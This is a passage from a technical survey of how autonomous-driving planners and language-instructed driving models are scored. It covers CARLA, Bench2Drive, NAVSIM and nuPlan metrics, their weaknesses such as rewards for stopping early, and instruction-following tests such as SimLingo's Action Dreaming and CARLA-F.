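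Besides halving vehicle collisions, the warnings roughly halved red-light violations for both versions and cut collisions with fixed objects by about a third or more. The pedestrian rates also fell, but they are too low for a change of 0.01 or 0.02 to mean much. Driving off the road became half as common for LLaVA and slightly more common for Vicuna. The LLaVA version also got stuck more often, which is consistent with LMDrive slowing down whenever it receives a warning. Shao and colleagues don't report route completion for this track, so it isn't clear whether the car drove more safely but got less far.

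### Stop lines and human interventions

The penalty factors can also hide frequent small violations. *DriveMLM* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested several planners in CARLA, measuring both the driving score and miles per intervention, the average distance the car drives before someone has to take over. The tester counts a takeover whenever the car collides or breaks a traffic rule, then lets the car continue from a safe place until it reaches its destination.

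Of two earlier planners, ThinkTwice had a higher CARLA driving score than InterFuser (70.9 against 68.3) but drove fewer miles per intervention (0.40 against 0.70). Wang and colleagues explain that ThinkTwice often crossed the stop line, which CARLA penalizes only minimally. The CARLA benchmark Longest6 is even more lenient. According to *LangProp* (2024), it sets the stop-sign factor to 1.0, so running a stop sign does not lower the score.

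Miles per intervention has the opposite weakness, because it counts crossing a stop line and hitting a pedestrian as one takeover each. InterFuser needed fewer interventions than ThinkTwice but had a lower infraction score (0.72 against 0.75), so its infractions were probably more serious on average. Its higher miles per intervention therefore doesn't show that it was safer.

### What the formula leaves out

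The CARLA driving score has no term for near misses. A car that pulls out to overtake and forces an oncoming driver to brake hard can still score 100, as long as there is no collision. LaMPilot-Bench is meant to measure time-to-collision, but its formula does so badly.

Like LaMPilot-Bench, the CARLA driving score counts collisions the same regardless of speed or who caused them. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the car hit another vehicle and a pedestrian then walked into the stationary car. The paper calls this a second collision.

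The penalty for driving off the road is mild. A car that drives a tenth of the route on the sidewalk without hitting anyone scores 90, while one that runs a single stop sign scores 80.

The score also doesn't measure whether a car follows commands about speed, such as "slow down". Later versions of the Leaderboard can even penalize a car for obeying that command, because they deduct points for driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

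### Multiplying and adding

The LaMPilot driving score subtracts a fixed amount for collisions, while the CARLA driving score multiplies route completion by an infraction score. The advantage of multiplying is that a planner can't get a good total from only one of the two. For example, a car that never moves has a perfect infraction score but a total of zero.

The driving score multiplies penalties instead of subtracting fixed amounts, so the points lost to a collision depend on what the score would otherwise have been. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score. On a finished route with no other infractions, that removes 50 points. If the car has already run five red lights, the score is down to 17, and the same collision removes only 8.

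Multiplying route completion by infraction penalties still lets progress make up for harm. On a single route, a car that hits a pedestrian and covers 80% of the distance scores the same as a car that covers 40% safely. This is even easier across routes, because CARLA averages the route scores. Suppose a cautious planner finishes 80 of 100 routes without an infraction and gets stuck at the start of the other 20. It scores 80. A bolder planner finishes 90 routes but hits a pedestrian on 15 of them, and gets stuck at the start of the other ten. Its 75 safe routes add 75 points and the 15 with a collision add 7.5, so it scores 82.5 and ranks higher.

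LaMPilot's formula, which subtracts 5 points for each percentage point in the collision rate, would reverse the ranking of these two planners by a wide margin. Hitting a pedestrian on one route in a hundred lowers the CARLA driving score by at most half a point.

### When it pays to stop

Multiplication creates a further problem on long routes. A planner might run one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route. Its completion rises by 10 points with every kilometre, but its infraction score shrinks by 30%:

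| Distance driven | Leaderboard 1.0 formula | Leaderboard 2.1 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 2 km | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 km | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 5 km | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 10 km | 2.8 | 20.0 |

Under the original formula, this planner scores highest if it stops after 3 km. More generally, Zimmerlin and colleagues show that if infractions multiply a planner's score by an average factor *I* for every kilometre, its expected score peaks after −1/ln(*I*) kilometres. They estimated *I* at 0.43 for their own planner, TransFuser++, which gives a peak at 1.18 km.

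In a test on CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 km, TransFuser++ covered 68.5% of the distance and scored 0.96 when it drove as far as it could. When it was made to stop after 1.5 km, it covered 11.5% and scored 5.10, about five times as high, although its driving was no better.

LangAuto's routes are probably too short for a planner to raise its driving score by stopping early. At LMDrive's penalty rate of 0.60 per kilometre, the driving score would peak at about 1.7 km, far beyond the end of an average long route. Stopping early on LangAuto therefore improves LMDrive's infraction score but not its driving score.

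CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* made the problem worse by keeping the multiplication and adding three penalties, each with a factor that is either fixed at 0.7 or can fall as low as 0.7. They apply when a car fails to yield to an emergency vehicle, stays blocked in a scenario for four minutes, or drives much more slowly than nearby traffic. The slow-driving penalty can apply four times, once after each quarter of the route. A car that finishes safely but gets the full penalty all four times scores 24, while a car that keeps up with traffic and hits two pedestrians scores 25.

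Routes in this version were also many kilometres long, with around 100 difficult situations each. The highest score was only 6.8 out of 100, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). In the results that Zimmerlin and colleagues list, no planner covered more than 18.1% of the distance. They conclude that all the good entries stopped early, deliberately or not. Low completion alone doesn't prove that a planner stopped deliberately, since a bad planner also gets stuck, but the CARLA team confirms that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop.

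CARLA therefore changed the formula in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the repeated multiplication with

infraction score = 1 / (1 + sum of penalties)

Each infraction now adds to the sum: 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and staying blocked also add 0.4 each, and slow driving adds up to 0.4 per quarter of the route. A single infraction costs about as much as before, but repeated ones cost less in total:

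| Finished route with | 1.0 formula | 2.1 formula |
|---|---|---|
| One red light run | 70 | 71 |
| Two red lights run | 49 | 56 |
| One pedestrian hit | 50 | 50 |
| Two pedestrians hit | 25 | 33 |

Hitting a pedestrian now scores lower than running two red lights, as most people would expect. If infractions come at a steady rate, driving on always raises the score, as the earlier table shows. But stopping can still give a higher score when a planner predicts an infraction ahead. A car that has covered 90% of a route without an infraction scores 90 if it parks, but 50 if it finishes the route and hits a pedestrian at the last junction. The new formula also deducts less for hitting a second pedestrian, 17 points instead of 25.

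The CARLA team advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1, because 2.1's new formula raises scores overall. Anyone comparing two planners therefore has to check which version was used to score each one.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which replaces the infraction score with the average factor per kilometre, *I*. The planner in the example would then score 7 after one kilometre and 70 after ten. This also removes the advantage of driving a shorter distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalized score on CARLA's long validation routes and the official score on shorter ones.

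### Bench2Drive: shorter routes and a success rate

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed *Bench2Drive*, a widely used CARLA benchmark, with 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around a single situation such as a car cutting in or a blocked lane. They chose short routes because, in their view, a little bad luck changes the score too much on long ones. A car that covers 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two. They also argue that such heavy penalties encourage overcautious driving.

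The success rate, reported alongside the driving score, is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. A route on which the car hits a pedestrian therefore counts as a failure, whereas the driving score can still give it half credit. The success rate complements the driving score but can't replace it, because it treats all failures alike. A planner that rolls through stop signs can have the same success rate as one that hits pedestrians.

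Bench2Drive also has two scoring protocols. One includes Leaderboard 2.0's slow-driving penalties in the driving score. The other leaves them out and reports speed separately, as "efficiency". According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), this is the car's speed as a percentage of the surrounding traffic's speed, averaged over 20 points along the route. *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) gives results under both protocols:

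| Planner | Score with slow-driving penalties | Score without them | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 129 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 158 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 | 69 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 70 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 198 |

Hydra-NeXt gains 8 points from the change of protocol alone. VAD and ThinkTwice have almost the same score with the penalties, but ThinkTwice leads by 20 points without them. ThinkTwice drives more slowly than the traffic around it and finishes more routes without an infraction, while VAD is faster and makes more mistakes. This difference doesn't show in the scores with the penalties. UniAD and VAD also swap places in the ranking when the protocol changes.

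Slow driving may not explain the whole change, because the second protocol also gives the car more time to finish. Leaving out the penalties has a drawback too, since a planner can then keep its score up by driving very slowly. Readers can't notice this without the efficiency figure.

### How much of the driving the planner does

A Bench2Drive score can also conceal whether a planner steers by what its cameras see or by the route's target points. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, tested a planner that ignores its cameras, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next target point. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, it scored 48.57, close to UniAD's 53.42 and VAD's 52.37.

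They traced part of this to the benchmark's standard controller, which turns planned waypoints into steering. The controller sometimes steers towards the target point instead of following the plan, and in some situations it does so in more than half of all frames. When they switched this behaviour off, UniAD's score fell by 34 points to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, at 52.49. With only ten routes, small differences could be due to chance, but a drop as large as UniAD's is unlikely to be.

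A controller that receives target points can make the correct turn even when the planner misunderstood the instruction. Withholding target points from the planner alone is therefore not enough to test instruction following.

### One ranking number or several

A competition needs a single number to rank its entrants, and fixing the formula in advance prevents teams from choosing whichever measure makes their planner look best. Looking at only one part of the score can also be badly misleading. By infraction score alone, TransFuser++ would look about ten times better when it stops early (0.43 against 0.04), but only because it drives less.

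The driving score's formula fixes how much each kind of harm counts. Under the original formula, hitting one pedestrian lowers the score about as much as running two red lights. Few passengers or regulators would agree with that weighting, and they can't undo it if they see only the total. With separate counts per kilometre, they can apply their own weights, as in the calculation for LMDrive above.

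Reporting route completion and the infraction score separately also helps explain a low driving score. *BLUE* (2026) reports both alongside the CARLA driving score for this reason, and *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) uses them to find out whether a planner fails mainly by getting stuck or by breaking rules. The distinction is especially useful for instruction-following planners, because a wrong turn mostly lowers route completion while a crash mostly lowers the infraction score.

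But each separate measure still needs checking. Bench2Drive's comfort score divides a run into one-second segments and counts how many stay within limits on acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning, so a stationary car always passes. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found errors in the code that made moving cars fail too often. Across eight planners, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary, and VAD ranked as the most comfortable while standing still 48% of the time. When the researchers corrected the code and scored comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06 and VAD dropped to fifth.

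## Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop scores? NAVSIM and Bench2Drive compared

If open-loop and closed-loop scores ranked planners in the same order, developers could do most of their testing without a simulator. Wang and colleagues examined this in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* by collecting other researchers' published results for planners tested both ways. They did not run any planners themselves.

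### L2 error and the CARLA driving score

Wang and colleagues found both an L2 error and a CARLA driving score on Bench2Drive for seven planners, under the protocol that penalizes slow driving. The L2 errors appear to come from recordings of simulated driving, so they are not comparable with the nuScenes figures. Both rankings below run from the lowest value to the highest.

| Planner | L2 error | Rank | CARLA driving score | Rank |
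|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 1 | 37.72 | 2 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 2 | 52.80 | 6 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 3 | 39.42 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 4 | 65.89 | 7 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 5 | 39.88 | 4 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 6 | 42.91 | 5 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 7 | 23.63 | 1 |

UniAD has the lowest error and the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt's error is 26% higher, but it scores 28 points more.

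Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Since a low L2 error is supposed to be good, a perfect predictor would give −1 here. If *d* is the difference between a planner's two ranks and *n* is the number of planners, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The squared differences in the table add to 64, so ρ = 1 − 384/336 = −0.14. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, which does not match their table. Neither value is statistically significant.

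Even the −0.14 correlation depends on TCP, which is worst on both measures. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, so planners with larger errors tended to drive better. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but L2 error would have been a poor way to choose among them.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM replaces the distance from the human path with a check of what would happen if the car followed the plan. A simple controller drives a simulated car along the planner's four-second path while other road users replay their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls the result the PDM score (PDMS), after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model. For each scene,

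PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner estimates it could safely have covered.
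- TTC is 0 if the projected time-to-collision falls below a threshold at any point, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits, and otherwise 0.

The benchmark also excludes easy scenes, where a car that keeps its speed and direction scores above 80, and scenes where the human driver scores below 80, often because of annotation errors. This filtering lowers the constant-speed car's score from 79 to about 22 and raises the human score from 91 to 95. A network that receives the car's speed, acceleration and a navigation command but no images scores 65.6, compared with 83 to 84 for the planners with cameras tested in *NAVSIM*. On nuScenes, a similar network had matched a planner with cameras.

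### A gate and a deduction

A zero in either NC or DAC makes the plan's score for that scene zero. The table applies the formula to five made-up plans, none of which leaves the road or drives uncomfortably.

| Plan | Progress | TTC | Weighted average | NC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 80% of the possible progress safely | 0.8 | 1 | 91.7 | 1 | 91.7 |
| The same, but gets too close to another car | 0.8 | 0 | 50.0 | 1 | 50.0 |
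| Stands still | 0 | 1 | 58.3 | 1 | 58.3 |
| Makes full progress, hits a static object | 1 | 0 | 58.3 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Makes full progress, hits another car | 1 | 0 | 58.3 | 0 | 0 |

The last three plans have the same weighted average, so the car that hits another scores lower than the one that never moves only because of the gate. If a collision instead subtracted a fixed 20 points, the last plan would score 38.3, more than the 25.0 for a plan that makes a fifth of the possible progress and gets too close to another car without touching it. With the gate, no amount of progress can make up for hitting a road user in the same scene.

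NAVSIM averages scores across scenes, so progress in some scenes can still make up for collisions in others. Suppose a cautious planner scores 80 in every scene, while a bolder one scores 90 in 97 scenes out of 100 and zero in the other three, where it hits a car. The bolder planner averages 87.3 and ranks higher. Under LaMPilot's penalty of 5 points for each percentage point of collisions, the cautious planner would rank first.

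Readers can't recompute a planner's PDMS from its average subscores, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns, because NAVSIM applies the formula scene by scene. UniAD's averages would give 79.3, but its actual PDMS is 83.4. A plan that hits a car usually fails the TTC check too, and multiplying the averages counts both failures, even though the scene can lose its points only once.

### Eight planners on both benchmarks

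Wang and colleagues found complete results on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive for eight planners. The comparison uses driving scores from the Bench2Drive protocol that leaves out penalties for slow driving.

| Planner | Collision avoidance (NC) | Drivable area | TTC | Progress | PDMS | CARLA driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
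| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between PDMS and the CARLA driving score is 0.90, far stronger than the correlation between L2 error and the driving score. Among the components of PDMS, progress has the highest correlation (0.83), followed by drivable-area compliance (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and collision avoidance (0.45). Readers can reproduce all five figures from the table.

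The planner with the higher PDMS is the better one in 25 of the 28 pairs. All three mistakes are among the ten pairs formed by the five planners with the highest PDMS, and the correlation within that group is 0.60. PDMS is therefore better at separating weak planners from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried a shorter formula, NC × DAC × EP, and got the same correlation of 0.90. The correlation stayed the same when they also dropped NC, so the collision measure adds nothing to the prediction for these eight planners.

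### The safest planner on NAVSIM comes fifth

SafeDrive has the best results of the eight planners for collision avoidance, drivable area and time to collision, but only the fifth-highest CARLA driving score. *SafeDrive* (2026) reports 61 collisions in 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. DriveSuprim, the next best, has a collision score of 98.6, or roughly 170 collisions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to SafeDrive's caution. They think it keeps so far from other traffic that it drives too slowly in closed-loop simulation, is penalized for its slowness and runs out of time.

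Two facts count against this explanation. SafeDrive's progress score is the third highest of the eight, above those of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in closed loop. *Hydra-NeXt* also explains that the protocol behind these driving scores leaves out slow-driving penalties and allows more time. SafeDrive could still have lost points by getting stuck in live traffic, which a four-second test would hardly reveal. Separate figures for route completion and infractions would help settle this, but the comparison includes only the driving score and success rate.

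### Why collision avoidance predicts so little

The correlation may be weak because almost all the collision scores are close to the maximum. Six of the eight planners score between 98.1 and 98.6. *NAVSIM* reports collision scores of 97.7, 97.9 and 98.0 for the same planner, TransFuser, trained with three different random seeds. If chance in training alone can move the score by 0.3 points, the order of planners within a half-point range is weak evidence of which is safer.

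The other possible reason is that the closed-loop score rewards progress, since it starts from route completion. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight planners on all 220 Bench2Drive routes and found a correlation of 0.85 between the driving score and efficiency, which measures speed relative to other traffic. Efficiency isn't in the score's formula, but planners that stall or crawl leave routes unfinished.

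The bunching near the maximum explains most of the table, but not SafeDrive, whose collision score is clearly ahead of the rest. SafeDrive is only one planner, though, and removing it raises the correlation for collision avoidance from 0.45 to 0.67 and for TTC from 0.59 to 0.79. The correlation for progress rises only from 0.83 to 0.89.

The emphasis on progress probably contributes too, though Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' correlation does not prove it, since a better planner may drive both faster and more safely. Either way, the 0.45 shows that small differences in NAVSIM's collision score are a poor guide to a closed-loop score that also depends on finishing the route, not that avoiding collisions matters little for safe driving.

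### Eight planners and borrowed numbers

With only eight planners, the correlations are very uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.55 to 0.98 for PDMS, 0.31 to 0.97 for progress, and −0.37 to 0.88 for collision avoidance. The last two intervals overlap so much that the data don't establish that progress is a better predictor than collision avoidance.

Besides using different planning methods, some planners have much larger image-processing networks than others, and some use lidar as well as cameras. A stronger network could raise both scores, so the correlation does not show that improving a planner's PDMS would improve its closed-loop driving.

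Wang and colleagues excluded planners whose published results came from visibly different configurations, but two results listed under the same name can still come from separately trained models. Hydra-NeXt, for example, was trained for Bench2Drive on two million frames recorded in CARLA, while NAVSIM has its own training set of real driving. A planner could score well on one benchmark and badly on the other because its training worked better for one of them.

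Closed-loop scores can also vary by about 5 points between runs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues got 87.2 when they ran SparseDriveV2 themselves, close to the published 89.2. They also found that Bench2Drive gives planners different route information in the test than the planners had in training. The target point was typically 4.9 m ahead of the car in the training data, but in the test it was typically 64.6 m ahead for UniAD and 16.6 m for VAD. In runs without the controller's own steering, moving the target points closer to the training distance raised VAD's score on ten routes from 52.5 to 59.3 and UniAD's from 19.8 to 26.1. UniAD's score was still about half of the 53.4 it had reached with the controller's help. Faults in the closed-loop test may therefore cause part of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results.

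### On nuPlan, the rankings reverse

An earlier comparison, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), ran every planner on the same data instead of borrowing numbers. It used nuPlan, which combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator and gives planners exact positions and maps instead of camera images. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human's path. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, time-to-collision and comfort over 15 seconds of simulated driving.

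| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, reactive traffic | Closed-loop, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 92 | 93 |

For the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the reactive closed-loop score is −0.77. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of all, even though it gets no information about other road users. In one scene, it picks the same lane as the human, but its small errors build up until the car leaves the road. IDM picks a different lane, which gives it a poor open-loop score, but follows that lane without trouble.

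*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, cautions that IDM may have an unfair advantage because similar rules control the reactive traffic. But IDM scores almost the same with replayed traffic, so any such advantage can't explain much of its lead.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise sharply while its driving stays the same. It uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and a learned correction for the rest. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the car drives exactly as it would with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged one open-loop and two closed-loop scores.

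More accurate forecasts of what other road users will do don't guarantee better driving either. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined several forecasting models with planners. In some cases, versions of the forecasting models with up to 86% fewer parameters led to closed-loop driving that was as good or better.

### Better open-loop substitutes

*NAVSIM* compared PDMS with nuPlan's closed-loop score across 151 planners and found that PDMS predicted that score better than nuPlan's open-loop score did for every type of planner. This comparison is less independent than the one with Bench2Drive, because PDMS is a reworked version of the closed-loop score it was used to predict. *NAVSIM* also warns that a planner with a high PDMS may not have a high closed-loop score, since PDMS doesn't account for reactive traffic or compounding errors.

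Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) addressed the second problem in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* by adding another stage to NAVSIM. Before testing any planner, they generate camera images from positions around where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner then makes a new plan from each position, and the positions nearest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most towards its score. Across 83 planners, the added stage raised the correlation between NAVSIM's score and nuPlan's closed-loop score from 0.83 to 0.89, while L2 error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

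The second stage is much harder for planners. One camera-based planner scored 62.3 on the original images and 61.0 on generated images of the same views, but only 44.2 from the shifted positions. Most of the drop therefore comes from being away from the human's path rather than from image quality.

### Within one family of models

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports a much closer link between open-loop and closed-loop results. The researchers trained models of one design at different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving. Their open-loop measure was the training loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what road users did. As the researchers used more computing power, both the loss and the number of failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell steadily, roughly following a power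 law.

This doesn't contradict the nuPlan result. Dauner and colleagues compared planners with different designs, inputs and training goals, and any of these differences can improve one score while harming the other. Baniodeh and colleagues kept the design fixed and adjusted each model to be about equally assertive. A developer enlarging one model can therefore learn more from open-loop results than someone choosing between unrelated planners.

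However, their closed-loop measure also rewards imitation. A run fails if the car causes a collision, or if it makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. Two of the three conditions thus measure similarity to the human driver, whom the models learned to imitate in training. Because the measure combines all three, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured collisions separately and found that they also fell as models trained on more scenes, though the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes for models that imitate human driving.

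For general vision-language models, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores depends on which ability the open-loop test measures. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found that closed-loop driving had a correlation of 0.66 with recognizing what is in a scene, 0.60 with combining information about the scene, and 0.42 with higher-level reasoning.

### No test changed the instruction

None of these studies gave a planner different instructions in the same scene to see whether its driving changed. NAVSIM supplies one of three codes (left, straight or right), while the Waymo models receive a rough line to follow. A planner could do well on these tests without being able to follow verbal instructions from a passenger.

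PDMS does remove one of L2's faults, because it doesn't penalize a plan for differing from the human's. In the earlier example, the passenger asks for a change to the left lane while the human driver keeps straight on at 10 m/s. Suppose the lanes on both sides are free and the car could safely cover 40 m in four seconds. The planner that changes to the left lane scores 100. The one that ignores the command and drives at 9.7 m/s scores 98.8, losing points only because it makes 97% of the possible progress. The planner that changes to the right lane also scores 100, and so would the one that ignores the command if it drove at 10 m/s.

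## SimLingo: obeying instructions in predicted paths, in simulation and when the instruction is unsafe

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test that changes the instruction while the scene stays the same, and a planner trained for it. SimLingo is a VLA with about a billion parameters that drives in CARLA using only a front camera. It receives the image, the car's speed, and either GPS target points or a short command such as "turn left". It outputs a path for steering and a series of timed positions for speed. By default, it writes a short comment on what it is about to do and why before producing these outputs. It drives well by the usual measure, the CARLA driving score, scoring 85.1 on Bench2Drive with target points and 86.1 with commands.

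### One scene, several instructions

Renz and colleagues point out that when software writes the instructions after the drive, as it did for LMDrive, a planner can often work out the right action from the images alone and has no need to learn from the text. Their remedy, which they call Action Dreaming, gives the same moment several different instructions, each with its own correct path:

1. The software takes a moment from a drive by a rule-based expert, including the positions and speeds of the vehicles nearby.
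2. It picks something else the car could have done, such as braking, speeding up, moving to another lane or heading for a traffic cone.
3. A simple vehicle model calculates the path this would produce over the next 2.5 seconds, while other road users replay their recorded movements.
4. The software writes an instruction to match and records whether the path would be safe.

The car never drives these paths, so the instructions can include crashing into objects or driving onto the sidewalk. A switch in the prompt sets whether SimLingo should obey every instruction or reject the unsafe ones, and the model was trained equally on both settings. The training scenes come from one CARLA town and the test scenes from another.

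### What counts as obeying

Each kind of instruction has its own pass condition. The last row of the table comes from *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used the test on its planner, LinkVLA.

| Instruction | The predicted path passes if |
|---|---|
| Speed up, slow down | A line fitted to the planned speeds rises or falls by more than 5% of the present speed |
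| Reach a given speed | The final speed is within 20% of the requested speed, or of what the car could reach in the time |
| Change lane | It ends closer to the end of the path made for the instruction than to the end of the expert's path |
| Drive towards an object | It is closer overall to the path made for the instruction than to the expert's path |
| Stop | The planned speed falls below 0.1 m/s at some point |

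(If the path towards an object nearly matches the expert's, the planner must instead stay within 1 m of it on average and within 30% of its speed.)

The speed conditions are ambiguous because the definition doesn't say whether the 5% applies per second or per predicted position. At 10 m/s, 5% per second requires an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², which a passenger might hardly notice, while 5% per position requires 2 m/s². A car that is already stopped can't pass "slow down".

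SimLingo passes 73.0% of the tests on average. A version trained only on CARLA's own navigation commands passes far fewer, which Renz and colleagues report as 28.2% in their text and 24.5% in their table. That version passes 3.2% of the lane-change tests, so SimLingo evidently learned to follow these instructions from the new data.

A second group, Wang and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto and Zhejiang University, also reports results. The starting point for their model, LinkVLA, has exactly the same driving score as SimLingo, so it is probably SimLingo itself.

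| Instruction | Starting point | LinkVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| Slow down | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| Reach a given speed | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Change lane | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| Drive towards an object | 74.7% | 91.4% |
| Stop | 60.9% | 97.3% |
| Mean | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Without the new "stop" category, the baseline averages 71.9%, close to the 73.0% that Renz and colleagues report. LinkVLA uses one shared vocabulary for words and positions on the road, and it also learns to describe a path in words. It is much better than SimLingo at changing lanes and stopping, but hardly better at slowing down.

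### What this repairs, and what it leaves open

Action Dreaming removes the main fault of L2 error, which penalises a planner for obeying an instruction the human driver never received. The table uses the earlier example of a passenger who asks for the left lane while the human driver keeps straight on. Its entries are for predicted paths long enough to show the whole manoeuvre.

| Plan | Average L2 from the human path | Action Dreaming |
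|---|---|---|
| Changes to the left lane | 1.75 m | Pass |
| Ignores the command | 0.60 m | Fail |
| Changes to the right lane | 1.75 m | Fail |
| Moves just over halfway and straddles the line | 0.9 m | Pass |
| Crosses two lanes to the left | 3.50 m | Pass |

A planner that ignores the passenger now fails, and so does one that picks the wrong side. But the condition only checks that the path ends closer to the centre of the new lane than to the centre of the old one. A path that ends 1.8 m to the left therefore passes, because it is 1.7 m from the new centre and 1.8 m from the old, although a car that stopped there would straddle the lane marking. A path that overshoots into the lane beyond the new one also passes.

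The test is also open-loop, so the planner never has to continue a manoeuvre it has begun. Passing it does not show that the planner is safe, because some of the instructions are to hit something.

### CARLA-F: the same planner has to drive

*SafeDriveVLA*, published in October 2026, tests SimLingo in closed loop on a new benchmark, CARLA-F, whose 210 routes start where Bench2Drive routes do. The benchmark removes all other traffic and turns every light green, so neither should keep the planner from following instructions. Each route begins with a target speed, followed by one or more manoeuvres, such as a right turn and then a lane change. The software places the first instruction where the road offers the most choices, and it can build several routes with different instructions from the same starting point.

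Each instruction stays in force until the next one arrives. For a lane change, the evaluator checks whether the car spends most of the last fifth of the stretch driven under that instruction in the correct lane. For a turn, the car must end within 15 m of the correct position, which is a loose limit but enough to show that it took the right exit. Once a planner fails a manoeuvre, all later ones on the route count as failures too.

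The table gives the share of instructions each planner followed. ORION, another VLA, accepts only fixed command codes. The instruction counts are inferred from the printed percentages and reproduce the overall averages exactly.

| Manoeuvre | Instructions | SimLingo, text | SimLingo, codes | SafeDriveVLA, text | ORION, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 55 | 83.6% | 100% | 92.7% | 100% |
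| Turn right | 51 | 80.4% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Go straight on | 85 | 45.9% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 94.1% |
| Change to left lane | 33 | 0% | 15.2% | 63.6% | 60.6% |
| Change to right lane | 29 | 0% | 6.9% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| Follow the road | 58 | 63.8% | 82.8% | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| All | 311 | 52.4% | 73.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |

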